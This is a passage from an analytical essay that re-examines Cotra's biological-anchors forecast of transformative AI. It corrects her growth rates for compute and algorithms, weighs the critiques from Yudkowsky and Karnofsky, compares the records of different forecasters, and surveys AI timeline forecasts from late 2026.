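| Cotra's, with algorithms corrected | 5.5 | 2036 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 | 2031 |

Correcting Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress brings the date forward by 15 years, and correcting her estimate of physical compute brings it forward by 14. Alexander is right that the error on algorithms was larger, but only slightly. The error on physical compute came from small differences in spending and hardware prices, which multiply together, and from developers training their models for longer, which Cotra had not modelled.

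These dates only illustrate the relative size of the errors. In Cotra's actual model, spending on the largest training run rises from $20 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, much faster than 1.4 times a year, and then grows more slowly as it approaches its cap. So the 2051 in the first row is close to her real median partly by luck.

Alexander also says that Cotra and Davidson expected a total improvement of 3.6 times a year. This looks like a slip, since a few paragraphs earlier he gives the same number for growth in physical compute alone. If Cotra had expected total growth of 3.6 times a year, her forecast would have reached 1e35 FLOP in about 2041, and her median would have been much earlier than 2050.

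In the discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a reader suspected that social pressure had fixed Cotra's answer in advance, and that with a better figure for algorithmic progress she would only have adjusted something else. Alexander replied that she had only one usable study, and that even rounding its result in the other direction would have left the forecast far too late. The calculation above supports his second point, since the study's own rate, a halving every 16 months, gives about 2044. The reader answered that Cotra's 2022 update had shortened the forecast in several other ways, so the model did leave room for adjustment. That is true, but it doesn't show that anyone used that room to reach a preferred date.

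Cotra's inputs also did not look slow compared with other forecasts of the time. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, estimated several of the same quantities. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model and got a median date for transformative AI of about 2090. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years. They expected the compute needed for a given level of performance to halve every 1.6 years, which was faster than Cotra assumed but about twice as long as the nine months Epoch AI estimated that December.

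In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a different criticism, which Alexander quotes. He thought the model was overconfident because Cotra gave the compute requirement a very wide probability distribution but entered the rates for hardware prices and algorithms as single numbers. In the table, changing only the algorithmic rate moves the date by 15 years, with the requirement held at 1e35. If Cotra had allowed for a range of rates, the model would have given more probability to early dates. A formal test might also have shown how much the forecast depended on the input she had studied least.

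### How fast algorithms have improved

The figure of 3.0 is uncertain. Its main support is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation relating a model's performance to its size, training data and publication date. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is equivalent to efficiency growing 2.8-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to yearly growth of 6.4-fold down to 1.8-fold.

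The interval is wide partly because newer models tend to be both larger and better designed, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The trend implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold, but a gain that large appears nowhere in the data, probably because early researchers didn't train language models with very large amounts of compute. Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and more data, and only 5–40% to algorithms.

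Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They changed one component at a time in a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to see how much compute each improvement saved. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain.

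Two bigger changes were the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers and the Chinchilla rule for balancing a model's size against its data. Both became more valuable as models grew. Extrapolating to the compute developers used in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1 times a year. For very small models the gain might be only 20-fold. The extrapolation is long, since their largest transformer had 29 million parameters. They also left out better data and the recent training methods that teach models to reason.

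If they are right, a better growth rate wouldn't fix Cotra's equation, because it treats compute and algorithms as separate. When better algorithms help mainly at larger scale, a slowdown in spending also slows algorithmic progress. The measured rate of progress also depends on which older model is used for comparison. In one of their examples, a series of ever-larger transformers improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, and not at all compared with a simpler transformer. A large part of the historical trend comes from abandoning LSTMs, but that gain can't reduce Cotra's requirement, which assumes the methods of 2020, when developers were already using transformers.

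The slower estimates of algorithmic progress still give dates well before 2050. If physical compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, the calculation behind the table gives about 2033 with Gundlach and colleagues' rate, and from 2028 to 2034 across Ho and colleagues' confidence interval. For its 2032 forecast, METR assumed that software efficiency was growing 5-fold a year, but called estimates of algorithmic progress "still highly uncertain". The other main uncertainty Kwa named is how much of an AI researcher's work each increase in effective compute will automate.

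## Was the method wrong, or only its inputs?

Except for Aschenbrenner, the forecasters discussed so far keep Cotra's equation and change the numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to warn about AI risk, thought no choice of numbers would help. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a long imaginary dialogue with Open Philanthropy and earlier forecasters, he argues that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that forecasters can't use brains to predict when AGI will arrive.

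### The 20-watt argument

Yudkowsky starts with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 1e13 operations per second and that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computation people can buy, how much they know about building minds, and how much computation a given level of knowledge requires. Moravec had a good graph of the first but almost no information about the other two.

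Later forecasters replaced Moravec's quantity with a different one. Around 2006, somebody on the internet added up the computation in all of evolution and got about 1e43 operations. Yudkowsky saw Cotra's brain-sized networks as another such substitution.

Yudkowsky then applies the same argument to power instead of computation. A brain uses about 20 watts, yet nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. That comparison looks absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people accept the comparison of computation only because they know less about how each uses it.

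Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time, accepted the challenge in a reply that Scott Alexander quotes in his 2022 essay *Biological Anchors*. Karnofsky said he would be interested in a forecast based on power if AI improved steadily as it used more power, showed insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of power use, and started succeeding at vision and speech as it came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. There would also have to be no better measure available. He thought computation roughly fitted this description.

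This is a good answer to the analogy, but it isn't enough to forecast a date. A record like that shows that AI improves with compute, but it doesn't show that AI will match people at any particular number of FLOP. The forecast needs such a number, or at least a range narrow enough to be useful.

### Would a new approach make the estimate obsolete?

Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find methods that needed less compute than the one Cotra based her estimate on. He thought that by 2040 they would be using a different approach, not a more efficient version of the old one. Cotra's model allows for algorithmic progress, and Yudkowsky tested her rate of progress against past results. He did not believe that somebody could match GPT-2 using only pre-2017 methods and about twice the compute, or play professional-level Go with 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute, as her rate seemed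 to imply.

*Biological Anchors* reproduces evidence from chess offered by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had advised Cotra. Modern software would have let a team win the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than 1,000 times. On this measure, software matters less than hardware. But software matters much more for playing at the 2015 standard, because the old programs basically can't be scaled up that far.

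Cotra's question resembles the 2015 one. She asked how much computation the methods of 2020 would need to do something no system had done. If those methods were like a 1995 chess program, they might need an astronomical amount, or no amount might be enough. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, still defended the focus on compute. He argued that growth in compute has driven most of the progress in AI, partly because it lets researchers run more experiments and makes new methods worth using. If so, compute can be a fair basis for forecasting dates even when nobody can name the next method.

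So far the methods of 2020 have gone further than Yudkowsky expected. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Nobody has strictly tested this, since no developer has trained a network that large with 2021 methods, and some of the later gains came from training models to reason. But anyone who relied on his guess would have expected AI to stall around 2023. Astral Codex Ten concludes that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind has happened, and that Cotra's assumption of smooth, measurable progress has mostly held.

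The same retrospective credits Yudkowsky with being right that AI would come sooner than Cotra forecast. He had argued that if deep learning would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a faster method first, so AI would come before 2050 either way. It now looks as if deep learning itself will be fast enough.

Yudkowsky's prediction that the estimate will prove too late is in some tension with his argument that it isn't evidence about when AI will arrive. He has an imaginary Open Philanthropy raise this objection in the essay, and admits "there's some justice to that". He replies that the biological estimate would tell us very little on its own terms, and that he expects it to be too late because of his own, separate view of AI. On that view he places the median "well before 2050", though he declined to name a year.

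He also brought up Platt's law, a half-joking rule that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away, as Cotra's roughly did. Karnofsky objected that the historical data fit the rule only loosely and that his own median was forty years. The rule is a reason to suspect that forecasters adjust their numbers until they sound reasonable, but it can't show that a given forecast is wrong. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, for example, a thirty-year forecast made around 2000 was right.

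### "Why not admit that the intuition comes first"

In December 2025 Yudkowsky called his critique "clearly correct in retrospect". He blamed Open Philanthropy more than Cotra, because the foundation had commissioned and promoted the report and, he believed, let it guide funding. He recalled staff telling him that Cotra's views were representative and that grant applicants should expect decisions to rest on roughly those premises. He said he probably would not have objected if the foundation had labelled the report as obviously wrong but possibly useful to build on.

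Others remembered it differently. One defender said that many of the foundation's staff had expected AI sooner than Cotra did, and that most of its AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk. An engineer who worked on Davidson's model said that its basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021, a year before ChatGPT. These replies concern how much the foundation relied on the report, but they don't address whether the method was sound.

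Yudkowsky's exchange with Kokotajlo was about the method itself. Kokotajlo recalled that the values he had tried in Cotra's spreadsheet gave a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky answered that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050 equally well, Kokotajlo should admit that he starts with an intuition and then looks for inputs to match it. Kokotajlo thought the model had instead shifted his intuitions, though he said it was hard to be sure. He agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions and that intuition still plays a central role in his own forecasts.

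Any equation gives different answers for different inputs, so the two dates alone don't discredit the model. Whether it is discredited depends on whether the inputs can be chosen from evidence. Those for spending, hardware and algorithms can be, at least roughly, and later measurements showed that Cotra's growth rates were too low. Yudkowsky's charge is much stronger for the compute requirement, where there was very little evidence in 2020. One participant defended Cotra's model by comparing it to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several factors. His point was that nobody thinks the equation is false. But Drake's original inputs gave anything from 1,000 to 100 million civilisations, so a correct equation can still leave the answer very uncertain.

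The blogger nostalgebraist had a related complaint. According to Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, he thought Cotra's model depended mostly on the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it does, people can eventually afford even to rerun evolution, so the elaborate anchors add less than they seem to. He also mentioned briefly that the forecast for algorithms was another weak point. Alexander thinks he was wrong about hardware prices but right that a complicated model can depend on one or two poorly supported numbers.

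Alexander had missed this in 2022. To see how sensitive the model was, he changed the weights on the anchors, cut the spending cap from 1% to 0.1% of GDP, slowed economic growth and the fall in hardware prices, and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes "don't really do much". But he had made them all at once. Faster algorithms bring the date closer while the lower cap and slower growth push it back, so large effects could have mostly offset each other.

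Cotra published alternative settings, which showed readers that the date could move by decades. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists a median of 2090 for her conservative estimate and 2040 for her aggressive one. Even the aggressive estimate was ten years later than the date Kokotajlo remembers getting.

### Bounds or a climate model?

Karnofsky conceded much of this in advance. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed that nobody was likely to build TAI by the brute-force route Cotra had costed, and that factors missing from the model would almost certainly matter. He still thought the model was useful for ruling out some timelines. On Cotra's numbers, by 2060 somebody could afford some of the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and researchers would have had forty years to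 solve the other problems. Given that, he found it hard to see how anyone could put the chance of TAI by 2060 below 25%.

Cotra's report contains a version of the same argument. Once one route is affordable, somebody will probably take that route or a cheaper one, so the model's dates should, if anything, be too late. She thought other considerations suggested the dates were too early, and treated the result as a central estimate.

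This answers Yudkowsky's point about unknown routes if the expensive route would work. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, which is why his guess about GPT matters so much. Karnofsky thought something close to it probably would, and events since then have fit his view better.

However, the argument can show that low probabilities are unreasonable but gives no reason to think that high ones are. Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who put the probability of TAI by 2036 below 10% or above 50%. The lower limit has held up well. The upper one would have excluded Kokotajlo, whose median was about 2030. It rested on Karnofsky's sense that a probability above 50% carries a burden of proof and that too many uncertain things would have to happen. He later said that the report gave people no positive reason to abandon short timelines they held on other grounds.

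Kokotajlo compared Cotra's framework to a climate model, and the alternatives to extending a temperature graph or polling people with vaguely relevant credentials. He thought everyone should start from her model and adjust it. For instance, someone who believes data is the real constraint can raise the compute requirement and replace the trend in algorithmic progress with a trend in data collection.

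Karnofsky rejected the comparison with climate models. As he understood it, a climate model tries to include every major influence on temperature, while Cotra's model leaves out influences that people can already identify. Kokotajlo's flexibility also has a drawback, because if every objection becomes a change to the compute requirement, the framework can accommodate any view of AI, and people have to choose between those views on other grounds. But the framework does give them common terms. Cotra and Kokotajlo could trace a nine-year gap between their forecasts to a disagreement about a few orders of magnitude of compute, which would have been hard if they had compared only the dates.

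### Whose forecasts did better?

Defenders of the report point to its spending forecast. In 2020 Cotra expected someone to spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025. Two years later, the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050.

Companies rarely publish these costs, but their executives have given rough figures. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2024 that some models then in training cost closer to $1 billion. Altman's figure may cover more than the final run, but even half of it is more than $35 million, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022. So Cotra was about right, while the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was already too low in the year they gave it. This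 is a real success for her, but she made this forecast by extending a trend in spending, without using any biology.

Yudkowsky's own record is harder to score because he mostly refused to give dates. At nineteen he called 2020 the most realistic estimate for superhuman AI, a mistake his 2021 essay brings up. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030, though *Biological Anchors* notes that he wasn't entirely serious. In December 2022 he wrote that a child conceived that month "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. One defender of Cotra took this to imply a median date of about late 2028.

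If you read Yudkowsky's hints as a forecast of 2028 to 2030, the midpoint between his forecast and Cotra's 2050 is about 2039 or 2040. If TAI arrives after that, Cotra was closer. The comparison is generous to Yudkowsky, because AI that can kill everyone may well come later than TAI. He rejects this way of judging the forecasts. By his account, he told Cotra that neither of them knew, that her premises were false, and that if she insisted on hearing which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long.

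People close to Open Philanthropy had also given earlier dates. In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for human-level AI without seeing one another's. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, with 2034 in the middle. Ord, who had given 2034 himself, offered this as evidence that Yudkowsky was wrong about Oxford. It also counts slightly against the report, because eight people with no shared model gave a typical date sixteen years earlier than Cotra's, and theirs now looks better. The sample is tiny and the answers span 55 years, but it shows that a forecaster in 2020 could have expected human-level AI in the 2030s without hindsight.

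### What would make the forecast too slow?

TAI has not arrived, and the economy is growing far more slowly than 20–30% a year. Cotra defines TAI by the growth AI would cause if people used it wherever it was profitable, so TAI could exist for a while before it appeared in the GDP figures. For now, anyone who calls the forecast too slow is comparing it with newer forecasts rather than with TAI's actual arrival date.

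Her forecast also spread its probability widely around the median. If TAI arrives in 2041, the forecast will have been too slow but not embarrassing, since she gave about a 30% chance of TAI by then. If TAI arrives by 2030, which had a probability of about 8% in the full model, the case against her will be much stronger.

One way to compare two forecasters is to divide the probabilities they gave to what happened. Cotra gave TAI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036. If it does, someone who had said 50% will have given that outcome 3.3 times the probability she did, and a reader who had trusted the two equally should put about 77% on the other forecaster being the better guide. If 2036 passes without TAI, Cotra's 85% beats 50% by a factor of 1.7, and the same reader should put about 63% on her. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives her best guess for 2036 as 18% instead of 15%, which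 lowers the first ratio to 2.8.

Neither result would settle whether the method was wrong. Kokotajlo used Cotra's own spreadsheet to get a probability of more than 50% for transformative AI by 2036, so an early arrival would support his view as much as Yudkowsky's.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The shortest prominent forecasts now put a milestone close to TAI within about a year. The AI Futures Project (November 2026), the group Kokotajlo leads, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The update gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

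Their main evidence is that AI already seems to be speeding up research at one company. METR (November 2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. METR studied only one developer and gave no date for TAI, and outsiders can't check much of its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

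AI that replaces AI researchers would meet the lower bar Cotra adopted in 2022. It would not by itself meet the 2020 definition, since the economy might take years to reach 20% growth even with such systems available.

If the AI Futures Project is right, Cotra's anchors may prove more accurate than her forecast date. At the corrected growth rates, effective compute will reach about 5e30 FLOP in 2027, about half the 1e31 median for her short-horizon hypothesis. That would be very close, but her hypotheses ran from 1e28 to 1e41, so one of them was always likely to be near the amount actually required.

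Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026), he gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Full automation sounds more demanding than TAI, because growth could reach 20% while people still did some of the work. His 2023 median for remote jobs was about 2063, so his forecast has moved more than twenty years earlier in three years, even though full automation looks like a harder milestone.

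The panel surveyed in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) is less convinced. Its members forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. They answered in April and May, before the evidence from Anthropic came out. Their milestone doesn't measure growth, and a weaker system might be enough for TAI if it automated the right research. But if AI doesn't outperform strong professionals at desk work until 2050, Cotra's date for TAI may not have been too late.
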